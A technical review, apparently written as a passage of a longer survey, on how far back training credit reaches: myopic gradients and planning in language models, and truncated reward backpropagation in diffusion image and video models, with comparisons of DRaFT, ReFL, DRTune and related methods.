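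Wu and colleagues found the same effect in multiplication. They trained the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model architecture with 124 million parameters, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, the ordinary model got 99% exactly right and the myopic one 26%. On easy problems there was no difference. In another test, they padded five-digit numbers with zeros. The ordinary model improved, apparently because it used the zeros' positions for calculation. Myopic training did not encourage this, and the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

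### Ordinary text

Blocking gradients to earlier positions hurt performance much less on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Current prediction only, with the ordinary model's past hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

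Reading earlier positions improved the ordinary model's predictions by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much. The second network, which could ignore the future, improved on the ordinary model by only 0.02. These results favour the breadcrumbs explanation, since the ordinary model gained a little from pre-caching and lost very little by doing it. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next token, but it soon fell behind. However, the passages were too short for these numbers to reflect preparation that helps hundreds of tokens later.

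Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters with and without gradients to earlier positions. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopic versions fell further behind as model size increased. These runs started from ordinary pre-trained models because there was too little data to train the large ones from scratch. Some of the growing gap may therefore reflect larger models having more pre-caching to lose and too little time to adapt. Starting from pre-trained models makes it harder to attribute the gap to the architecture, but it also makes the experiment more like truncated fine-tuning, where the model first learned without truncation.

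The gap depends on more than model size. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in a tiny four-layer model trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 under myopic training and 2.53 under ordinary training. The myopic model still represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary one. The two seemed to differ in how well they represented broader properties of the text, such as how far along the story was. The truncation, as they describe it, was also stricter, because it stops the gradient after the keys and values, so the weights that produce these do not learn from the later positions that use them. I suspect this explains part of the larger gap.

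If the two jobs of a hidden state compete, separating them should help. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) added a position after each token to make the prediction and left the original position to store information for later. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model of 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one of 1.7 billion, but some of the gain came from the extra computation. Compared with a control that had the same extra step but kept both jobs together, separation lowered the loss by about 0.02 at all five model sizes. By this measure, the competition is real but small, and it does not increase with model size over this range.

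### Features that reach early positions without credit

A feature can also appear at early positions through spillover. If the feature is useful at position 50, the network will learn to compute it there during training, and the same weights may then compute it at position 5. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

A simple task isolated the effect. The first ten tokens are random, and the next ten repeat whichever token was most common. Tracking the most common token doesn't help predict the first half, since those tokens are random. With myopic training and separate weights for the two halves, the model represented the most common token poorly in the first half. It represented that token better when the halves shared weights, even though the early positions still received no gradient from later losses.

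Spillover also mattered in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model tracked even the squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next, though less accurately than the others. Rofin and colleagues split each training update into three parts and estimated each part's contribution. For these squares, the 95% interval was 2.9 to 9.9 for shared weights and 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching, while the contribution from the immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero. These figures come from a single training run.

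But shared weights can only spread a feature that is directly useful at some position. In the sine task, no position benefits from computing its own sine, so sharing weights doesn't help. Rofin and colleagues found a similar limit in a task that required identifying which token most often followed "A". To solve it, a two-layer model must record at each position whether the previous token was "A", for later positions to use. Myopic models failed to learn the task with or without shared weights.

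### Later evidence on planning

Studies of planning in language models often use examples like "Someone who handles financial records is…", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) found that the hidden state at the article predicted the following word among its top five guesses about 90% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, showed that a model can use this information to choose the article. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest reliably chose "an" when needed. When they switched off that model's features for the planned word, it did worse at choosing "an".

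This is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because a representation of a future word shapes the words before it. It does not require pre-caching, because knowing that "accountant" is coming helps the model predict "an" as the next token, so even a myopic gradient would reinforce it. Evidence that a model looks ahead therefore does not by itself show that it learned to do so from the loss at later positions. Rofin and colleagues found that the features in Google's Gemma 2 that contributed most to predicting tokens further ahead also tended to have the strongest effect on the next token, which again favours breadcrumbs.

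Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model represented candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line, and that suppressing "rabbit" changed how the line ended. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B also completed the couplet with a rhyme, but its features for the rhyming word had an effect only at the last moment. In programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Qwen-3 also did little to prepare for its rhymes in Hanna and Ameisen's tests.

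Information about later text in a hidden state is only a plan if the model uses it to produce that text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) decoded the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models attended to the rhyming word in the first line instead.

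Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, are less sceptical. They changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it by altering hidden states at the end of the first line, and conclude that implicit planning is universal in models from about one billion parameters. Part of the disagreement is about where the information is stored. According to Ma and Rui, the intervention worked at the rhyming word itself in most open models, and a model can get the rhyme from there as a breadcrumb, without having stored a plan at the line break.

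How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that in written reasoning, hidden states generally predicted tokens less well the further ahead those tokens were. Foresight was longer only in tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar decline on an artificial grammar, but in a path-finding task the early computation held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. In path-finding, the first move is hard to choose without knowing what comes after it.

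### Hidden states and sampled tokens

Truncation does little harm when the same features serve near and distant goals, and more when early computation is useful only later. The experiments show this for next-token training on existing text. They involve no reward, and the model does not choose the tokens it learns from, so there is no need to assign tokens credit for a good outcome.

In reward fine-tuning with a policy gradient, a late reward can affect early positions in two ways. It directly credits the tokens sampled there. It also acts through hidden states, because the gradient that makes a late token more likely also adjusts the earlier computation that token depends on. Myopic training removes the second effect, while masking early tokens removes only the first unless the developer also detaches the hidden states. A language model trained only on the late tokens of its answers can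 therefore still learn to prepare for them at early positions. This may also change the early tokens, which depend on the same hidden states.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may encourage planning more than pre-training does. During pre-training, the text continues correctly even if the model predicted the wrong article, whereas a model that writes its own text has to continue from its mistake. If they are right, this pressure to plan depends on the early token receiving credit for what happens later, and a short credit horizon would remove much of it, though they did not test this.

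In a standard diffusion model, each step passes only the noisy image to the next. If the backward pass stops at that image, gradients have no other route to earlier steps through hidden states, so training on later steps can affect earlier ones only through spillover.

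## Image models trained through the last denoising steps only

Clark and colleagues found that spillover alone can change the early denoising steps a great deal. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model, with a method called DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning). Crediting one to ten of the 50 steps raised the reward more than crediting all of them, and the new weights had to run for at least 10 to 20 steps before the images changed much. A later study of a video model seems to conflict with these findings, since each extra credited step improved its results.

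### DRaFT, DRaFT-K and ReFL

DRaFT trains on the pathwise gradient of a reward model's score. To save memory, Clark and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W and trains a small correction. An adapted layer turns its input u into Wu + BAu, where A and B are narrow matrices with few entries. The same correction applies at all 50 steps. They also store only the noisy image at the start of each step and recompute the rest during the backward pass.

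DRaFT-K backpropagates the reward through only the last K denoising steps. K = 50 covers every step, so it gives the complete gradient. With K = 1, the gradient passes through only the final step, which removes the last of the noise from an almost finished image.

ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023, also differentiates a single step. It picks a random step near the end, stops the generation there, and jumps straight to an estimate of the clean image:

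x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ · ε(xₜ)) / αₜ

Here ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and αₜ and σₜ are the amounts of image and noise at that step. The reward model scores the estimated clean image instead of a finished one. In Clark and colleagues' version of ReFL, the step is chosen from the last 20 of 50. If only the final step can be chosen, ReFL and DRaFT-1 are the same method. Both still require running the sampler. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) points out that ReFL has to run it up to the chosen step.

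DRaFT-LV, the low-variance version for K = 1, adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, removes it with one step of the network, and differentiates the reward of the result. Doing this twice per image adds about 10% to the compute and makes training about twice as fast as with plain DRaFT-1.

### Results for different horizons

Clark and colleagues trained models with five values of K on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. Each run lasted 10,000 updates.

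| Method | HPSv2 after training | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2695 | |
| DRaFT, K = 1 | 0.3467 | +0.0772 |
| DRaFT, K = 5 | 0.3500 | +0.0805 |
| DRaFT, K = 10 | 0.3431 | +0.0736 |
| DRaFT, K = 30 | 0.3116 | +0.0421 |
| DRaFT, K = 50 | 0.3033 | +0.0338 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 | +0.0732 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 | +0.0841 |

"Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards" concludes that a smaller K, the number of final denoising steps that receive gradient, is better for both training time and final performance, but the score hardly changes between K = 1 and K = 10, peaks at 5, and is much lower at 30. Full backpropagation (K = 50) still improved the model, but by only 42% as much as K = 5. The gap would be wider at equal compute, because each update needs K backward passes through the network. DRaFT-LV also beat K = 5, so reducing the noise in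 the last step's gradient helped more than crediting four more steps.

The pattern was similar with a reward model that rates images for beauty on a scale of 1 to 10 and the names of 45 common animals as prompts. Results worsened as K rose beyond 10.

### Exploding gradients

Clark and colleagues' explanation is that gradients explode in long chains. Each denoising step changes the image only slightly, so the matrix that carries the gradient back through one step is close to the identity. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, write it out for flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models whose network predicts a velocity v instead of the noise:

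I − (σᵢ − σᵢ₋₁) · ∂v/∂xᵢ

Here σᵢ and σᵢ₋₁ are the noise levels before and after the step. The gradient for the first of 50 steps contains 49 such factors. The gradient becomes about 107 times as long if each factor lengthens it by 10%, and shrinks to about 0.6% of its length if each shortens it by 10%.

Clark and colleagues found that the gradients grew with K. They tried gradient clipping, which scales any gradient longer than a threshold down to that threshold, with thresholds from 0.001 to 1,000. With K = 50, the smallest thresholds improved training substantially and the largest impeded it, while with K = 1 the threshold made almost no difference. Clipping helped but did not close the gap between long and short horizons. A likely reason is that it shortens the gradient without changing its direction. If the terms for early steps have exploded, they still determine the direction, and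 clipping shrinks the useful late terms along with them.

They also found that the gradients for K above 30 were nearly at right angles to the gradient for K = 1. This might suggest that last-step training has little to do with raising the reward, but that does not follow. Let g be the last step's term and e the sum of all earlier terms, so that the full gradient is g + e. A small update along g changes the reward in proportion to

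g · (g + e) = |g|² + g · e.

Suppose e is 30 times as long as g and unrelated to it in direction. Then g · e is about zero and the reward still rises, even though the angle between g and the full gradient is about 88 degrees. The reward falls only if g · e is negative and larger in magnitude than |g|², as it was in the example with two choices.

The last-step gradient can therefore work better than the full gradient, even though it is biased and omits nearly all of the denoising steps. The full gradient correctly describes how the reward responds to a very small change in the weights. If that response is steep and uneven, an update of practical size overshoots, and a few extreme images can dominate a batch, which contained only 4 or 16 images in these experiments.

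The gradient through a long chain can vanish instead of exploding. *EasyTune* (2026) reports that in diffusion models for motion, the product of the factors shrinks towards zero at the noisiest steps, so full backpropagation hardly trains them. The horizon is then short in practice, even without truncation. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) found that extra steps could destabilise the gradient when the chain ran almost to the clean end, but made little difference when it stopped earlier.

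Wang and colleagues offer an alternative remedy to truncation. Their method, FlowBP-Sparse, credits chosen steps anywhere in the generation as if the later steps passed each change on unaltered, which replaces every factor in the product with the identity. FlowBP-Sparse and two variants that keep at most one real factor beat earlier reward-gradient methods on most measures across three image models. These methods also differ from DRaFT in other ways, but the results suggest that K = 50 did badly because of the long product of factors, and that crediting early steps can be useful when a method avoids this product.

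### Switching the new weights on and off

To see which steps had changed, Clark and colleagues split image generation between the original and fine-tuned models. In one test, the original model ran the first 50 − M steps and the fine-tuned model ran the last M, for M from 2 to 50. The images changed substantially only when the fine-tuned model ran at least the last 10 to 20 steps, so training through the final step had also changed what the model did at earlier steps.

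In the reverse test, the fine-tuned model ran the first M steps and the original model finished the image. The images again showed that using the new weights early was important. Both tests rely on sample images without scores, so they do not measure how much each part of the generation contributed to the reward.

The result arises because all the denoising steps share weights. The network receives the step number, so training could in principle produce a correction that acts only near the end, but the reward doesn't favour this. If the last step's gradient favours richer colours in the predicted clean image, the same tendency can act up to 50 times, because every earlier step also predicts a clean image and moves towards it. The final step can alter an almost finished image only slightly, so most of the gain from K = 1 probably comes from steps that received no direct credit.

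Clark and colleagues also tried penalizing drift from the original model, but the penalty compared the two models' noise estimates only at the last step, so it did not directly limit drift at earlier steps.

Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, ran a similar test and measured the results. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL with ReFL, using 40 denoising steps and crediting one step near the end. High image quality typically required using the fine-tuned weights for at least half the steps. The table compares images made entirely with the fine-tuned weights to images whose early steps used the original model.

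| Model and steps with new weights | HPSv2.1 (the training reward) | MPS (another preference score) | CLIPScore (match to the prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 40 | 37.80 | 15.50 | 29.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, last 30 | 36.83 | 15.45 | 30.10 |
| SDXL, all 40 | 39.31 | 16.36 | 31.96 |
| SDXL, last 20 | 37.02 | 16.32 | 33.69 |

Using the original weights for the early steps lowered the training reward, hardly affected the other preference score, improved the match to the prompt, and restored some of the variety that fine-tuning had removed. So the spillover into early steps raised the reward without improving the images by these other measures. However, Sorokin and colleagues ran the original model with classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt, and the fine-tuned model without it. Some of the better match may therefore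 come from guidance in the early steps.

Sorokin and colleagues also changed where the improvement happened without lengthening the horizon. In their method, three out of four updates start from a real image with noise added, so the model being trained does not generate the early steps. The gradient still passes through only one late step. After this training, using the new weights for only 10 of the 40 steps was enough to reach comparable or better quality. They suggest that in ordinary ReFL, the early steps have already raised the reward before the credited step runs, leaving less for the late steps to improve. If so, the effect of a truncated gradient depends on both K and which model produced the early steps during training.

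### Why a changed early step may still lack correct credit

Correct credit would move an early step towards states from which the finished image earns more reward. The switching tests show that the early steps moved and that this contributed to the finished look, but they do not compare the movement with what a reliable early gradient would have produced. Spillover carries what the last step learned over to the early steps, which helps if the same change is useful at both, as is probably true of rich colour. But the last step cannot change whether a picture contains one figure or two, so its gradient carries no information about which would earn more reward.

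Training only the last denoising step can improve an image's content as well as its colour and texture. After Clark and colleagues trained a model with DRaFT-LV on a mix of three rewards, it almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original model followed less than half the time. Two of these rewards partly measure how well an image matches its prompt, and the LoRA correction covered the layers that bring the prompt into the image. Training the last step to follow the prompt more closely could therefore have had the same effect at the early steps, which determine the content. This was an informal observation on one prompt.

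In Lee and colleagues' formula, the ideal target at a noisy step is the original model's output plus a push in the direction that most increases the expected final reward. The truncated gradient omits this push at the early steps, so a model trained with DRaFT-K can learn to finish any composition well but gets no direct information about which composition to begin.

Lee and colleagues argue that the usual tests miss the harm done by weakening credit to early denoising steps. Researchers had mostly used purely aesthetic rewards, or prompts that demand little specific content, to evaluate methods that do this. When Lee and colleagues combined a preference reward with prompts from GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, these methods performed much worse. Rewards rose much faster after they gave the early, noisy steps more weight and took the reward gradient at the finished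 image instead of at an estimated clean image. This is only indirect evidence about DRaFT-K, because the methods they redesigned weaken early credit rather than remove it, and the redesign changed two things at once.

A more biased method can sometimes be better. In a two-dimensional problem where the ideal push could be calculated, estimates based on only part of the path to the finished sample were sometimes more accurate at equal compute, because they were less noisy.

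### A video model that benefited from more steps

*Diffusion-DRF* fine-tuned Wan2.1, a video model with 1.3 billion parameters. The reward came from a separate vision-language model that answered questions about whether each video matched the prompt, obeyed physics and looked good. Training used 25 denoising steps. The evaluation used VBench-2.0, a benchmark that combines scores for creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics.

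| Steps with direct credit | Overall score | Physics | Common sense | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.99 | 48.40 | 55.52 | |
| K = 1 | 53.16 | 54.99 | 52.93 | 56 |
| K = 2 | 54.36 | 56.18 | 57.24 | 63 |
| K = 3 | 55.05 | 56.09 | 58.11 | 69 |
| K = 4 | 55.38 | 56.85 | 56.96 | 75 |

The overall gain at K = 1 is 0.17, less than the standard deviation of 0.26 between repeated runs at K = 4. But training through the last step alone changed the model considerably. The physics score rose by 6.6 points, while the other four scores fell. With more steps of credit, the model kept the gain in physics and recovered or improved on most of the other scores. The individual scores come from single runs and are probably noisier than the total, so the shift at K = 1 is more informative than the ranking of K = 2 to 4 in any one column.

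### Reconciling the two results

K = 1 achieved 96% of the best K's gain in the image model, but 7% in the video model. The two studies agree better on the direction of the effect, because Clark and colleagues also got a slightly higher score with K = 5 than with K = 1, and the score fell only at larger K. *Diffusion-DRF* tested K only up to 4, where training nearly filled the memory of its 80-gigabyte processors. Both results would fit a curve in which the score rises with K while the extra credit is useful, then falls once the gradients become too hard to follow.

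The number of steps is also a poor measure of how far back the credit reaches. Wan2.1's sampler takes large steps near the end of generation. With the listed shift of 5, the usual formula starts a step at a noise level of 5s/(1 + 4s), where s is the step's position under even spacing and a noise level of 1 is pure noise. The fourth step from the end has s = 4/25, so it starts at about 0.49. The last four steps therefore cover almost half of the noise range, with only three factors in the longest product. The last four of Stable Diffusion's 50 steps start from a much cleaner image. Wan2.1 may have gained from credit for noisier steps before the chain was long enough for the gradient to explode.

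The choice of metric probably matters as much. The image experiments used HPSv2 for both training and evaluation, so any change that raised the HPSv2 score counted as success. When Clark and colleagues trained with K = 1 on PickScore, another preference reward, the HPSv2 score rose by only 0.018, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. Diffusion-DRF was evaluated on a benchmark separate from its reward, and movement and physical plausibility may depend more on the early denoising steps than colour and detail do.

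None of these explanations is certain, because the studies also used different rewards, learning rates and numbers of updates. One trained a small correction to an image model, while the other trained the whole denoising network of a video model. A direct test would hold the model and reward fixed and vary the number of credited steps separately from the noise range they cover. It would also need a reward that late changes to colour and texture cannot satisfy, such as one for image symmetry, on which last-step training later failed.

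## Image symmetry: a property that late-step training failed to teach

Mirror symmetry is a demanding test for methods that credit only the last denoising steps, because it depends on the picture's layout, which a diffusion model determines early. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Five versions of earlier methods ended with symmetry errors between 0.73 and 0.78, while their own method, DRTune, which credits steps along the whole generation, reached 0.055. Late steps can still teach some symmetry, since last-step training roughly halved the error when another group reran the comparison. Early credit did better in both experiments, but the reason is harder to establish.

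### When a diffusion model fixes the layout

Broad shapes emerge from the noise before fine detail does. Natural images have most of their energy in broad patterns, whereas the noise is equally strong at every scale. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, write the ratio of signal to noise for a pattern of spatial frequency k as

SNR = ((1 − t)/t)² / |k|^α

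where t is the noise level, from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, and α describes how quickly energy falls off in finer patterns. Take α = 2, a typical value for photographs, and choose the units of k so that a pattern with k = 1 becomes as strong as the noise at t = 0.5. A pattern four times coarser reaches that point at t = 0.8, one four times finer at t = 0.2, and one sixteen times finer at about 0.06.

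This gives the order in which information becomes available, but not the moment when a particular model commits to a layout. To find that moment, Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, predicted the finished image from the noisy one at every step, in a single jump. They then used CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to measure how well each prediction matched the prompt. The match rose steeply in the first 10 to 20% of denoising and then levelled off. They fitted a smooth curve s to the average scores and took the turning point to be where its curvature is greatest:

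κ = |s″| / (1 + s′²)^(3/2)

The turning point came 11% of the way through generation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 21% for FLUX.2-dev and 14% for Qwen-Image-2512. In a 50-step run, these points fall around steps 6, 11 and 7.

These figures are imprecise because the point of greatest curvature depends on the scale of the vertical axis, and a good CLIP match mainly shows that the right objects are recognisable. But the predicted images at the turning points already showed the main layout. Yu and Lu also compared activity inside FLUX.2-dev between images that met a requirement of the prompt and images that did not. For spatial relations, the difference was largest at step 3, the earliest they recorded, and then declined. For counts, it was clearest at step 7, and for attributes such as colour, it became widespread from step 7 onwards. This is more direct evidence about layout, although it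 comes from only ten prompts.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, reached a similar view by switching off a model's fine-tuned weights for ten steps at a time. Judging by sample images, doing this in early steps mostly affected the content, while doing it in late steps mostly affected the fine detail.

### Giving each denoising step its own reward

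Savani and colleagues measured how much each step changes the expected reward. They started from Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow-matching image models, which adds randomness to the sampler and gives every step of an image the same advantage. After each step, they completed the image with five quick deterministic steps and scored the result. If Rₜ is the score after step t, the gain from that step is

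gₜ = Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁

and the gains of all n steps add up to Rₙ − R₀, the total improvement over the starting noise. On 256 prompts, with PickScore as the reward, the average size of the gains was largest at the early steps and shrank towards the end. Part of this may come from the method of measurement, because early predictions are blurry and their scores can swing for that reason alone. The average also ignores the sign, so a large early value can include many steps that made the image worse.

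For training, each step's advantage is its own gain, normalised as in GRPO but over all steps and all images in the group. The images in a group share the same starting noise. Normalising each step separately would have inflated the tiny differences at the final steps, and it made training slower, though final rewards were similar.

Each step then gets credit only for its immediate gain, so the horizon is one step. But Rₜ already estimates how the finished image will score, as a critic does. If it equalled the expected final reward, the gain would be exactly the advantage defined earlier, and the short horizon would not bias the gradient. The real estimate is imperfect, but when Savani and colleagues also gave each step credit for later gains, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, the results did not improve significantly.

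Crediting each step with its own gain made training faster. With classifier-free guidance and PickScore as the reward, it also raised the GenEval score for object positions from 0.24 to 0.29, while Flow-GRPO left it unchanged. Without guidance, the two methods tied overall. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of gain in *DenseGRPO*. They found that with a standard amount of added randomness, nearly all samples had negative gains at late steps, so they set the randomness separately for each step.

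Yu and Lu go further and give direct credit only to two neighbouring steps before the turning point, masking the late steps instead of the early ones. With separate rewards for each object, count and relation in the prompt, this raised FLUX.2-dev's position score on GenEval 2, a harder version of GenEval, from 73.3 to 76.9. But all the policy-gradient methods they compared used the same early window, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of crediting early steps.

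### How DRTune reaches the early steps

DRTune differentiates the reward back through the generation, as DRaFT does, but makes two changes. Most samplers compute the next noisy image as

xₜ = aₜxₜ₋₁ + bₜε(xₜ₋₁) + cₜz

where ε is the network's noise estimate, z is fresh random noise, and a, b and c are fixed numbers. A small change in xₜ₋₁ therefore reaches xₜ in two ways: directly, multiplied by aₜ, and through the network, which sees a different input and responds to it. The second route brings in the matrix ∂ε/∂x, and a long product of these matrices is what makes gradients explode.

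The first change is to block the gradient at the network's input. The network still sees the same noisy image, so generation itself is unaffected, but the backward calculation treats that input as a constant. Only the direct route remains, and the contribution of step t to the gradient becomes

(∂r/∂xₙ) · (aₜ₊₁ ⋯ aₙ) · bₜ · (∂ε/∂θ)

Each matrix in the long product is now a number known in advance. In Stable Diffusion, the product of these numbers over the whole chain is at most about 15. Given the reward's gradient at the finished image, we can compute each step's contribution without backpropagating through the other steps.

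The second change, which this makes possible, is to train only a few steps spread evenly over the chain. To train five of the 50 steps, for example, each update credits every tenth step from a random starting point, and the others need no backward pass. Wu and colleagues found that crediting about 10% of the steps worked well for generations of 20 to 50 steps. They also stop each generation early, as ReFL does.

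The FlowBP-Sparse method of Wang and colleagues uses a similar approximation for flow-matching models, where every a equals 1, but scores the finished image.

### Symmetry and six other rewards

The symmetry error compares an image I with its mirror image:

error = ‖I − flip(I)‖₁ / std(I)

A perfectly symmetric image scores 0. Dividing by the standard deviation of the pixel values stops the model from earning a good score by making the whole image nearly one colour. If the difference is averaged over pixels, two unrelated halves with normally distributed pixel values would score about 1.13. Wu and colleagues added CLIPScore to the symmetry reward to keep the images faithful to their prompts.

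The other six rewards were PickScore, the preference score HPSv2.1, an aesthetic score, CLIPScore alone, how well the image survives JPEG compression, and the removal of books from images whose prompts ask for them. Every method trained a LoRA correction for two hours on four A100 GPUs, with 50 denoising steps. The table gives results for three of the rewards, each from a model trained on that reward.

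| Method | Steps with direct credit | Symmetry error (lower is better) | PickScore (higher is better) | Book detection (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL-10 | One of the last 10 | 0.751 | 0.2488 | 0.0029 |
| ReFL-20 | One of the last 20 | 0.733 | 0.2491 | 0.0021 |
| DRaFT-LV | The last | 0.765 | 0.2477 | 0.1024 |
| DRaFT-10 | The last 10 | 0.725 | 0.2456 | 0.0050 |
| AlignProp | A random number, counted from the end | 0.784 | 0.2297 | 0.9266 |
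| DRTune | Five, spread over the chain | 0.055 | 0.2492 | 0.0001 |

On PickScore, DRTune beat ReFL-20 by only 0.0001, and all the methods except AlignProp were within 1.5% of one another. On symmetry, DRTune's error was 13 times lower than the next best. Someone who compared these methods only on human-preference rewards would have little reason to care which steps received credit. Wu and colleagues attribute the symmetry result to DRTune's training of the early steps, which affect the global layout more.

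The book test complicates this explanation. Whether a picture contains books is also something a model probably settles early, yet ReFL-10 almost eliminated them with credit for a single late step. So the fact that a model decides something early does not by itself put it beyond the reach of late-step training. A plausible difference is that ignoring the word "books" is the same change at every noise level, so what the network learns at a late step carries over to the early ones. For symmetry, the early steps have to arrange the two halves to match, while a late step can only reduce the mismatch between halves that already exist. (The models might also have learned to repaint books until the detector missed them.)

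### AlignProp reached the early steps and still failed

AlignProp (Prabhudesai and colleagues) backpropagates through a random number of steps between 0 and 50, counted from the end, so it often credits early steps. It still had the highest symmetry error, so crediting early steps was not enough to teach symmetry within this budget.

This failure is weak evidence about symmetry in particular, because AlignProp came last on all seven rewards. Its updates take much longer, and it needed so much memory that Wu and colleagues had to split each batch in two. It seems to have learned little in two hours. Longer horizons helped in the original experiments, which compared versions after 100 epochs rather than equal time. On a human-preference reward, the untrained model scored 2.74. Training through the last step raised the score to 2.91, through the last ten steps to 3.14, and with the random horizon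 to 3.30.

Prabhudesai and colleagues adopted random horizons for AlignProp because backpropagating through every step made the model collapse within two epochs, producing the same image for every prompt. They cite Tallec and Ollivier's result that random truncation can remove bias, but AlignProp's formula omits the correction factor that this requires. The first of 50 steps gets credit in only about 2% of updates, and its term is not scaled up to compensate. Credit therefore reaches the early steps, but on average it falls linearly from the last step to the first.

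Blocking the gradient at the network's input helps other methods too. With this change, AlignProp reached a similar reward in about half as many iterations. A version of DRaFT that credits all 50 steps trained successfully only with the change. Without blocking, the gradient grew rapidly once about 15 or more steps received credit, which fits the earlier explanation of why long horizons did badly in Clark and colleagues' experiments.

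### A biased gradient that was good enough

DRTune's advantage did not come from a more accurate gradient. DRaFT-10 computes exact gradient terms for its ten steps and omits the other forty. DRTune's terms are all approximate, except the one for the last step it runs, because they leave out how a change at one step affects the network's output at later steps. For example, if an early step moves a face towards the centre, the later steps will draw the eyes and hair in the new place, but DRTune's gradient does not include this effect.

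A simple case suggests why the approximation can still be useful. Suppose the strength of some pattern in the finished images follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the starting noise has standard deviation 1. In a flow-matching model that has learned this distribution exactly, adding one unit of the pattern to the starting noise adds s units to the finished image. The approximation assumes it adds one unit, whatever the pattern. Broad patterns vary a lot between images and fine ones vary little, so the approximation understates the influence of early steps on layout and overstates their influence on texture. But s is always positive, so the approximation still gives the correct sign for the effect of a change to the early image. Tallec and Ollivier's truncated gradient, in contrast, had the wrong sign. This is only a partial explanation, because real images do not follow bell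 curves and the sign of a weight update could still be wrong when many patterns share the same weights.

*LeapAlign* (2026) argues that blocking the network's input discards too much of the gradient and leaves optimisation incomplete. Its method instead builds a two-step version of the full generation and backpropagates through that, which keeps one link between an earlier and a later step. Wang and colleagues compared these methods on the image model FLUX.1-dev, using HPSv2.1 as the reward, and measured how often objects were in the right positions.

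| Method | GenEval position score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.75 |
| DRTune | 20.75 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 22.00 |
| ReFL | 22.25 |
| LeapAlign | 22.25 |
| DRaFT-LV | 23.25 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 27.25 |

Here the last-step method, DRaFT-LV, improved positions by 2.5 points more than DRTune did, a difference of about ten images out of 400 that could easily be chance. The result still shows that crediting early steps gives no automatic advantage on layout. HPSv2.1 does not specifically reward correct positions, so early steps may receive little useful information about them even when the credit is accurate. The best method, FlowBP-Bridge, spreads its credit over the generation and keeps one link through the network. This fits LeapAlign's objection, although LeapAlign did no better than ReFL.

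### A rerun with a shorter chain

*SHORTFT* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2025) avoids the long product by shortening the chain. During training, it jumps over long stretches of the generation using a model that others distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5, meaning they trained it to reproduce the original's results in only four steps. The reward can then travel back to the early steps through a few real network evaluations, without having to block the input. Different parts of the generation also get their own additional LoRA corrections, so the early and late steps no longer share all their trained weights. After training, the fine-tuned model runs all 50 steps as usual.

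Guo and colleagues repeated the symmetry comparison with six hours of training on two A800 processors per method.

| Method | Symmetry error | Reduction from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.853 | |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.418 | 51% |
| DRTune | 0.207 | 76% |
| ShortFT | 0.138 | 84% |

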